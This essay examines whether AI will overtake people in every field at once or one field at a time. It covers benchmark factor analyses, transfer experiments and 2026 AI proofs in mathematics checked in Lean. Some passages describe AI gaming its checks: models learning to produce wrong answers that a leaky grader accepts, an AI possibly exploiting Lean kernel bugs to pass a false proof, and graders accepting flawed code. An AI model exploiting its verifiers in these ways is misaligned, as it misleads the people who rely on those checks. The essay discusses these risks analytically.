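In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts, later republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). They argued mainly about whether a single AI could grow from unnoticed to dominant within weeks. Much of their disagreement came from different views of what intelligence consists of.

Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that develops a set of tools for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could be tools of this kind. Engelbart's team first publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools,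 and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ideas, and that these insights usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He has since taken a similar view of minds. According to AI Impacts, he thinks the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general, and that most of the value lies in the more specific ones.

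Yudkowsky objected that Hanson treated minds as things that get cheaper but never change internally. He wrote that a chimpanzee's brain has a quarter of the volume of a human's, yet four chimpanzees do not equal one human, and that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of our DNA but cannot understand 95 per cent of what we can. He took this as evidence that modest changes in design can bring enormous gains across many fields. He thought general AI mostly doesn't work until all the parts are in place, and then makes a jump like the one from chimpanzee to human. Hanson later replied, according to AI Impacts' summary, that language and cultural evolution seem to have come from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear difference in its architecture.

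They also disagreed about Cyc, a project to create AI by building a vast database of logically connected facts, largely by hand. Hanson liked the project. Its founder, Doug Lenat, had concluded from an earlier program that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, which Hanson summed up as "architecture is overrated". Yudkowsky thought anyone who admired Cyc must have an extremely different picture of how intelligence works.

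Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. It still could not learn quickly by 2011, when Hanson allowed that it might have the wrong content or format. Yudkowsky was also right that a few methods could serve many purposes. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 forum post that scored the debate's predictions, points out that a better transformer would help with speech, language and images alike. But the post gives Hanson a slight edge overall. Neural networks achieved little until developers trained them with huge amounts of computing power, which Yudkowsky had not expected, and language models depend on an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. Patel and Han's finding that better data contributed more than better methods between 2019 and 2025 also favours Hanson.

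Commenters on the post still disagree about whether progress came from many small insights or a few large ones. Altman has described GPT-4 as a hundred little improvements on GPT-3, but one commenter replies that the transformer's key idea was simple and that most of the rest was computing power and engineering.

General learning methods that depend on data don't by themselves favour either conception. If a general learner needs separate data for each field, it will surpass people one field at a time, in the order the data becomes available. It will surpass them in many fields at about the same time only if data from one field also helps it in others.

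### One factor behind the scores

One way to look for a connection between domains is to check whether models that do well on one kind of test also do well on others. Psychologists have made this comparison for people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones. For AI models, the tests are benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If models ranked in the same order on every benchmark, by matching margins, this sum would capture all of the variation. The equivalent sum for people's test scores typically captures 40 to 60 per cent.

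According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component captures about half the variation in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Every benchmark, from hard science questions to software repair, counts positively towards this component. Epoch AI estimated the many missing scores from the nearest matches in the data, which may make the benchmarks seem to agree more than they do.

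Other studies give higher figures. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes the oldest one in the table, by Ilić and Gignac (2024), and adds a smaller analysis of its own. The others are *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026).

| Study | Data | Share of variance in the main factor | Further factors |
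|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | About 66% | Not given by Krakauer |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% | One, borderline |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | None large enough to keep |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | None |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | A large set of model responses | Almost 70% | Up to two |

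The shares depend on which models and tests the researchers include, so differences between the shares mean little. Including models with a wide range of release dates also inflates the shares. A model from 2025 does better than a model from 2019 at nearly everything, so almost any two tests will rank them in the same order. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own correlations, which have a median of 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind.

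Krakauer dealt with release dates by analysing each period separately. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models from the period that began with reasoning models in September 2024. The drop could mean that models have started to specialise, but Krakauer says four models are too few to confirm this. Any four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so a large second component could easily be due to chance.

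Epoch AI's second component is weaker statistically but easier to interpret. Models score high on it if they are good at long computer tasks and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all Anthropic's, and the five lowest are all OpenAI's. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this work did not make its models equally exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found much the same pattern in May, although the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had come within a point of the general index.

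A common factor could arise in two ways. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds. Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern slight evidence for the contingent world, and heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries somewhat stronger evidence. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) still listed the cause of the correlations as an open question.

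Crossings could also cluster in the contingent world if companies funded progress in every field at once. But the common cause would then be investment, and a field that nobody funded would fall behind.

### Human level differs from test to test

Even a perfect common factor wouldn't establish that AI passes people in every domain at once. The factor describes how models compare with one another, but when AI passes people in a given domain depends on how models compare with people, who find different things hard than models do.

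*Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula behind Epoch AI's index. A model's predicted score on a benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. If people score H on the benchmark, the model's predicted score equals theirs when C = D + ln(H/(1 − H))/α.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 140 and an α of 0.1, but people score 50 per cent on one and 88 per cent on the other. Models match people on the first at a capability of 140 and on the second at about 160. If capability rises by 10 points a year, models reach the human score on the second benchmark two years after the first, even though a single capability score predicts every model's results on both. At 100 points a year, the gap would be about ten weeks. A common factor is therefore compatible with either conception,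 and the length of the gap depends partly on the speed of progress.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds people to the comparison. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single scale can rank both. The lab therefore fitted four scales to the scores of the models and nine groups of people. The table leaves out the scale for older question-answering tests because nobody had run recent models on the tests that define it.

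| Skill | Best models in late August 2026 | Projection if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group | Already passed |
| Long tasks carried out as an agent | About level with skilled generalists | Past a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts | Level with domain experts by spring 2027, past top performers by mid-2028 |

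These dates are uncertain because only 6 per cent of the possible scores exist and the method placed the human groups differently in four of the ten runs, which moves some crossings by months or years. In those four runs, the best models were still below the average person at abstract puzzles. In science, a specialist with a doctorate scores 43 per cent on one of the chemistry tests, against 81 per cent for the best model, but every model since 2023 sits above the human groups on this scale. The lab concludes that the tests measure broad recall more than the ability to do science, so the models' lead is less impressive than it looks. Even so, the staggered dates are what one would expect if models share a common factor and people have a different profile of strengths.

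### What training on one subject does for others

A correlation between scores in different domains doesn't show whether skill carries over from one to another or developers invested in all of them at once. To distinguish the two, researchers take a model, train it on only one subject, and test it on others.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports one such experiment, in which a 14-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics in two ways. One version learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct answer. The other learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating worked solutions written by a larger model.

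| Test | Before training | After reinforcement on mathematics | After imitating worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Both versions improved greatly at mathematics, but only the one trained by reinforcement also improved on all the other tests shown. The one trained by imitation got worse at coding, medicine and following instructions. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement changed the model's internal representations and choice of words less than imitation did, which may be why it preserved other skills. They also tested more than 20 existing models and found that most of those good at mathematics had not carried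 the gains over to other fields.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the mathematics score by 43 points and the science score by 15, but the medical score by less than 3. If transfer is this weak in general, a breakthrough in mathematics would do little by itself to bring forward a crossing in medicine.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, each on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects, then tested each copy on all four. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

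| Training subject | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic problems improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. The logic problems contained no algebra or geometry, so the model can hardly have learned new mathematics from them. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, and that practice at any kind of reasoning helped it use what it had learned. For logic and puzzles, which were probably rarer in pretraining, the model needed practice on the subject itself.

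Transfer between mathematics and code is also uneven. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), training a model to pick the best of several mathematical solutions also made it better at picking the best program, but training on programs helped little with mathematics. The researchers attribute this partly to the tests used to check programs, which give a noisier training signal than mathematical answers do. *ROSS* (2026), which retrains models on selected parts of their own answers, had similar but smaller effects. Training on mathematics improved all the other scores measured, raising one for using software tools over several turns from 44.1 to 45.6. Training on code raised that score from 46.3 to 49.4 but left mathematics roughly unchanged, with one competition score down by 1.8 points and two others up by 1.6 and 2.7.

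Sometimes a way of working carries over from one domain to another. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), models practised mathematics with a teacher commenting on their attempts. Their first attempts at coding problems were no better than before, but they made better use of feedback over the rest of the conversation.

These experiments mostly involve small models and subjects with clear right answers, so they provide little evidence about fields like negotiation or nursing. Larger models may transfer skills more. Epoch AI's August article notes that leading models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers probably never trained them on, and that they program almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Epoch AI thinks it possible that models are now "getting better at everything all at once", but says the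 evidence is less clear for tasks further from the training data. For now, the experiments suggest that reasoning habits transfer much more readily than knowledge of a subject. Fields where reasoning is the main obstacle might therefore cross the threshold together, while fields that depend on scarce data or practical experience cross it later.

### The case for specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that generality is the wrong goal. They say human generality is an illusion, because people are good at the tasks they evolved to do and can't see what they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player in history, is poor at chess by the standard of an ordinary chess program.

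Hassabis and Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are probably right, but this has little bearing on the single-event conception, because a superintelligence has to exceed people in the domains people care about, even if those are a small fraction of all possible tasks.

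Their claim that specialists outperform generalists matters more here. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which establishes that no learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem averages over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn, while real fields share much structure. They also cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding program, but one success doesn't show that specialists generally do better.

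Their other main argument is negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a system worse at another because the tasks compete for the same capacity. The paper contains no experiment on this and relies on a single review from 2017, before large language models. Yang and colleagues' experiments are a better test, and they did find interference. A model that trained on science and then on mathematics fell from 38.3 to 25.4 per cent on the science test. But most of the damage came from training on one subject after another. When the researchers mixed mathematics, science and logic together, the resulting model beat the specialists in two of the three subjects:

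| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subject only | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| All three mixed together | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |

The loss of about two points in mathematics is real negative transfer, but it is too small to keep a general model below human level for long. As Felten pointed out to Kelly, a general machine can perform worse than specialized machines and still outperform people.

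Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a general system might match a specialist if it developed specialised internal parts. Some large models already send each input to a subset of their parameters. This concession makes their claim harder to refute. It also weakens the claim's connection to the domain-by-domain conception, because one system with many specialised parts can still improve in many fields at once.

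Their proposed goal is even closer to the single-event conception. They define Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't, and they measure it by how fast it learns. Such a system would surpass people in each field soon after it started learning that field. If learning a profession took a week, one copy could learn about fifty professions in a year, and fifty copies could learn them all in a week.

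## Why fields with cheap checking go first: mathematics in 2026

How quickly a machine can learn a profession depends partly on how soon its work can be judged. A chess game has a result as soon as it ends, but the results of a medical treatment may not be clear for ten years. A quick, easy and reliable procedure for telling whether an answer is right is called a verifier. In 2026 mathematics had a better verifier than any other science, and AI advanced faster there than almost anyone had forecast.

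### How a model learns from a verifier

Training against a verifier repeats four steps:

1. A model writes many different answers to the same problem, say sixteen.
2. The verifier marks each answer right or wrong.
3. A training program adjusts the model's parameters so that answers like the ones that passed become more likely, and answers like the ones that failed less likely.
4. Developers, or another model, supply harder problems as the old ones become easy.

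The supply of harder problems matters because the training program learns from the difference between good and bad answers. If all sixteen answers to a problem pass or all sixteen fail, the program learns nothing from that problem. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance that sixteen answers include both a success and a failure is 1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16. That is nearly 100 per cent when p is 1/2, 15 per cent when p is 1/100, and under 2 per cent when p is 1/1,000. The model therefore needs problems it can solve only some of the time, and these change as it improves.

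AlphaZero's self-play is the purest example, because the rules determine the winner and the opponent improves as AlphaZero does. DeepMind applied a similar method to proofs in AlphaProof, one of the two programs that came within a point of olympiad gold in 2024. AlphaProof attempted millions of problems in a formal language and learned from the proofs that a computer verified.

A verifier is also useful after training. Even a model that succeeds only once in a thousand attempts has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 5,000. The verifier can then find the success without anyone having to read the failures.

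This works only if the verifier hardly ever accepts a wrong answer. Suppose it accepts every right answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then p/(p + f(1 − p)):

| Model's chance of a right answer | f = 0 | f = 1 in 1,000 | f = 1 in 100 | f = 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 100% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
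| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

A grader that wrongly passes one answer in a hundred is good enough for homework but nearly useless for open problems. Training a model with that grader raises this error rate, f, because the model is also rewarded for wrong answers that pass and learns to produce more of them.

### When checking takes a laboratory, a court or ten years

Developers can check all the answers in one round of training at the same time, but they can't start the next round until the checks are finished. If each check takes a second, a thousand rounds of checking take 17 minutes. If it takes a week in a laboratory, they take 19 years, and if it requires following patients for ten years, they take 10,000 years.

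Nobody would wait that long, so people use substitutes. They measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of whether the patient lives longer, or they simulate an experiment instead of running it. The substitutes are quick, but each one accepts some wrong answers, and a model trained hard against a substitute will learn to produce them.

Legal arguments are harder to check. A court may take a year to rule, and another judge might have ruled the other way. Nobody can rerun the case with a different brief to see which was better. Mock trials are faster, but success with mock judges may not predict success with real ones.

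These considerations suggest an order in which AI should pass people:

| Field | What decides whether an answer is right | Typical wait | Can computers supply new problems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | The rules | Seconds | Yes, by self-play |
| Formal mathematics | A proof checker | Seconds to hours | Yes |
| Software and computer security | Tests, or an attack that works | Seconds to hours | Yes, but tests miss some faults |
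| Chemistry and materials | An experiment | Days to months | Yes, but each one needs a laboratory |
| New drugs | A trial in patients | Years | No |
| Law | A ruling | Months to years | Only mock cases |
| Politics and business strategy | Voters, customers and rivals | Years, if ever | No |

The order is close to Diamandis and Wissner-Gross's schedule, except that they put physics beside mathematics. Anyone who ranks the fields at the end of 2026 already knows what happened in the top rows, so only the lower rows test the idea.

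Two kinds of case don't fit this pattern neatly. Programs that read mammograms did well early, even though it takes years to learn whether a woman had cancer, because hospitals keep old scans whose outcomes are already known. An archive works as a verifier until the program has learned all it can from it, but it can't supply harder cases on demand. Language models also learned to converse and translate without any verifier, by imitating a vast amount of human writing. Imitation can bring a model close to the level of the people it imitates, but going well beyond them probably takes some other signal of what is better.

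### From the unit distance problem to the Riemann hypothesis

At the start of 2026, people still did most of the checking of AI's research mathematics. In February OpenAI tested an internal model on First Proof, ten research-level problems set by leading experts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

The unit distance result in May was of this kind. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI's model disproved this, and outside mathematicians checked the proof by reading it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model was general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics. So the result doesn't show how much of the model's skill came from training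 against verifiers and how much from the rest of its training.

The Jacobian counterexample in July was far easier to check. The Jacobian conjecture is that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. One can confirm a counterexample by computing the determinant and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place. A computer can do this almost at once, however hard the counterexample was to find.

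By then, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics. On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said the tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) needed to find the solutions would have cost about 2,000 dollars. The model that found the solutions then translated its arguments into a form that a computer could check. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had paid to attempt without getting a solution.

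In September an OpenAI model solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics. OpenAI also released a proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, arranged in 372 groups of results, and disclosed that its model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company consulted an independent advisory group on how to publish the manuscripts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. The claimed full solutions therefore number roughly 234, or about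 6 per cent of the problems attempted.

The model solved six per cent of the problems, none of which any person had solved. Each result used very roughly 100 to 1,000 dollars of computing power. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, so the model was usually constructing a general argument rather than searching for a single case. Leech and colleagues judge at least three of the problems to be at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

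The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of their number is off by at most about 1.1 million. The hypothesis is usually stated in terms of the zeta function, which takes complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part) as inputs. Some of the inputs that make the function zero are well understood, and the rest are called the nontrivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The inputs with that real part form the critical line.

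AI approached the Riemann hypothesis in three stages within four months. In August an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Anthropic says that Claude started by generating and trying 650 ideas, and that the work took two sessions and 31 million output tokens. Scientific American reports that Claude soon gave up on the hypothesis itself but raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent. OpenAI's October release included a proof that no nontrivial zero is more than 3/8 away from the line. Scott Aaronson writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) that this result already had most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory.

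Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis and a generalisation of it, which he had found with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The proof is therefore weaker evidence that AI can do such mathematics without an expert than its fame suggests.

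It was still a great surprise. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that a few days earlier, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for when the hypothesis would be settled was 2035, and that a month before that, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Whether such a run of results makes mathematics a partial singularity depends on how one measures it.

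### What the proof checkers established

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code instead of a readable paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the release is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

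By chance, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions for such cases eight days earlier. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it? Does the code compile, that is, build without errors? Does it prove that statement and not a subtly different one? Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean? The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four the day after the release:

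- Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end matched the statement in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). He reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend.

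Using many checkers helps because a model trying to get a proof past Lean might exploit a bug instead of finding a valid proof. Aaronson notes that bugs in Lean's kernel have in the past allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit those that remain. So f in the table above is very small but may not be zero. Two of the checkers used in November reduce this risk because they come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. The communities also ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof, which hidden code in the original files could not affect.

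Formally checked AI proofs have a good record so far. Aaronson wrote on 20 November that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. Leech and colleagues counted 3 withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones within four days of OpenAI's October release, though they add that repairs are normal in research mathematics. Of the results in that release, 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof, but when they wrote, no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For now people have to make that comparison, which matters because a correct proof of the wrong statement does not solve the original problem.

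Hours after Alpöge's announcement, on the same day, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written entirely without AI. This allowed something close to a controlled comparison. According to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想一夜被"证明"两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), Masullo had worked on the proof for 12 years, and his teacher, the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad, had been studying it for months. They had planned to spend another year polishing it and showing it to experts. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours of its release.

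Unlike Masullo's draft, Alpöge's proof was not written for people to read. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes an expert on Alpöge's outline of his argument: "It reads like it was written by an insane person." The expert took it seriously only because of the Lean code. Nobody could follow the proof, but it gained acceptance in a day. Masullo's draft did not, although experts had been following it for months.

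### Why physics has no equivalent

In the comments on Aaronson's post, one reader asked how long it would be before AI finds a theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile gravity with quantum physics. Another asked for better treatments for disease and a workable fusion reactor. Lean can't check whether any of these has been achieved.

Lean could check part of the work in physics. If a physicist states a theory's assumptions exactly, Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from them. But physicists often calculate with objects that nobody has defined rigorously, which leaves nothing exact to check. Even a perfect derivation doesn't show that the assumptions are true of nature. For example, the Navier–Stokes proof is only about the equations, so physicists still need experiments to find out how well those equations describe water.

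Experiments in quantum gravity are also out of reach, because physicists expect the effects to become strong at energies nearly a thousand trillion times those of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator. Experts have to judge any new argument about quantum gravity, whether or not AI helped produce it, by its elegance, its consistency and its fit with other theories, and they may disagree for decades. By contrast, anyone could end the disagreement over Masullo's proof by writing it out in Lean.

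Theoretical physics therefore belongs later in the order than mathematics, even though the two look similar. AI could produce thousands of plausible theories, but finding out which is true would be as slow as before.

### What mathematicians think is left for people

Buzzard said after the Riemann proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him, along with a lecture in which Tao argued that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first to prove a result and more on digesting proofs. For Tao, digesting a proof includes explaining and refereeing it, and eventually giving the result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

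David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, had made a more radical case in April. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), he distinguishes official mathematics, the formal derivation of theorems from axioms, from "secret" mathematics, the intuition people use to decide what is worth defining and to see why a result is true. He thinks secret mathematics is the real work, and that the profession has hidden this by rewarding hard theorems and giving almost no credit for definitions or explanations.

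Bessis gives one of his own theorems as an example. He knew as soon as he thought of it that it was true and would be easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. Those definitions later appeared in a 700-page book by other people, and one was the key to his solution of a well-known problem. A machine that only proved theorems would have contributed little to this work. Hence his subtitle, "How AI could destroy mathematics and barely touch it", by which he means that AI could destroy the system of rewards while leaving the understanding to people.

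Bessis opens with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston, who died in 2012: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding." Some mathematicians held this view long before advances in AI gave them a reason to adopt it. This weakens the suspicion that Bessis is redefining a skill because a machine now has it, as Robinson accuses people of doing.

The distinction also fits the account of verifiers. Lean can check whether a model's proof is valid, but no program can yet check whether a definition is fruitful or an explanation enlightening. If that is what limits AI, it could for some time be far better than people at proving theorems but worse at finding good definitions and explanations.

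It is hard to say how long. On 25 November, five days after the original release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of its original length. Rubinstein reports that it passed every check by the next day. Length is easy to measure, so AI can work on it directly. A short Lean proof still isn't an explanation, and Rubinstein's attempt at a readable one had reached 265 pages by 22 November and was still incomplete. It relied on thirteen hypotheses that it stated but did not prove. He wrote it with three AI systems, which suggests explanation won't stay an exclusively human task either, though people still have to judge whether an explanation succeeds.

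The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further than Bessis in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that something is a proof only if people can share it and gain insight from it. They can define the word that way, but it changes little. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that hundreds of existing theorems assume the hypothesis. Their conclusions now stand, whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis is true.

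The October result on the zeros is an encouraging precedent. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had managed to unpack that proof, unlike other recent ones by AI. Aaronson expects the unpacking to take years for the full hypothesis, "since human mathematicians move only at biological speeds".

Credit is a separate dispute. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June, says authorship should remain human. Anthropic lists Claude as the author of some papers, while OpenAI puts only the company's name on its own. According to *Transformation*, David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, says authorship has always combined several roles, such as having the idea, writing the text and taking responsibility for mistakes. An AI can fill only some of these. About half of new mathematics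 papers already disclose help from AI, so the question affects many more people than the few who work on famous problems.

### The Goodhart singularity

Mathematics may have gone early because its results are easy to check. Tom Reed argues that automated AI research won't help much in fields where checking is hard. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), published in May, he accepts that AI may soon do all of AI research, but denies that superhuman ability in other fields would quickly follow. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

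Reed starts from the claim that models become good at what they can practise. He says much of the recent progress comes from custom-built training environments, in which one engineer may spend a week fixing a single observed failure. He thinks companies would not need to work skill by skill if one general ability were driving all the progress.

A model needs the right data to practice a task, and for most tasks there isn't any. Programmers leave behind the code itself, so a model that learns to predict code is learning to do the job. For most other work, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing it. Reed compares this with training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He notes that Claude writes persuasive advice about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

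Reed argues that even an enormous gain in data efficiency achieves nothing in a field with no relevant data. This is his answer to the usual reply that better methods will learn from less. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, it would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up the difference for AI in programming, and he says that most fields are in that position now.

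He also doesn't think a laboratory could simulate what it lacks. A system can't tell whether it is improving at a skill without access to the real task. Even in programming, he reports, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular test. He adds a more speculative point from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Some information, such as what customers will pay for a new product, doesn't exist until people make their choices, so no simulator could contain it, however intelligent.

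Reed concludes that an AI improving itself in isolation would get better at its tests while its ability outside them barely improved. He thinks superintelligence would still come, but through years of deploying AI in shops, schools and factories and learning from the results. He thinks AI companies might then come to dominate one industry after another, which is close to the domain-by-domain conception. Reed accepts that machines will take over AI research but rejects the single-event argument's premise that this raises their ability nearly everywhere else.

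The mathematics of 2026 is what he would expect, though nearly all of it came after his essay. A proof involves no customers or patients, so a laboratory with Lean can do the whole task itself.

### Replies to Reed

Häggström, himself a mathematician, draws a much more alarming conclusion from the Riemann proof. He argues that mathematical ability has a lot in common with the ability to do AI research, so the proof suggests that machines may be able to start improving themselves within months. He also reports that when someone suggested the Riemann hypothesis may simply have been easier than people thought, Nate Soares replied that radically better AI algorithms may then be easier to find than people think.

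This is a good argument that AI research will be automated early, since much of it is also easy to check. It doesn't refute Reed's main claim, because he accepts that this will happen and disputes what comes after. Refuting him would require showing that the results would spread to fields where the laboratory can't check its work.

They might spread through better learning. A new employee has no record of the job either, but picks it up in a few months. If automated researchers found a method that learned this quickly, a system could leave the laboratory knowing no profession and still master one after another. Researchers could test such a method by holding back whole games, programming languages or branches of science and measuring how fast a system learns them, so Reed's doubt that a laboratory could develop one without a varied set of real problems seems too strong. These tests are imperfect,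 but human brains also evolved on an imperfect range of problems. The system would still have to do each job for a while, and where results take ten years, even a perfect learner would have to wait for them.

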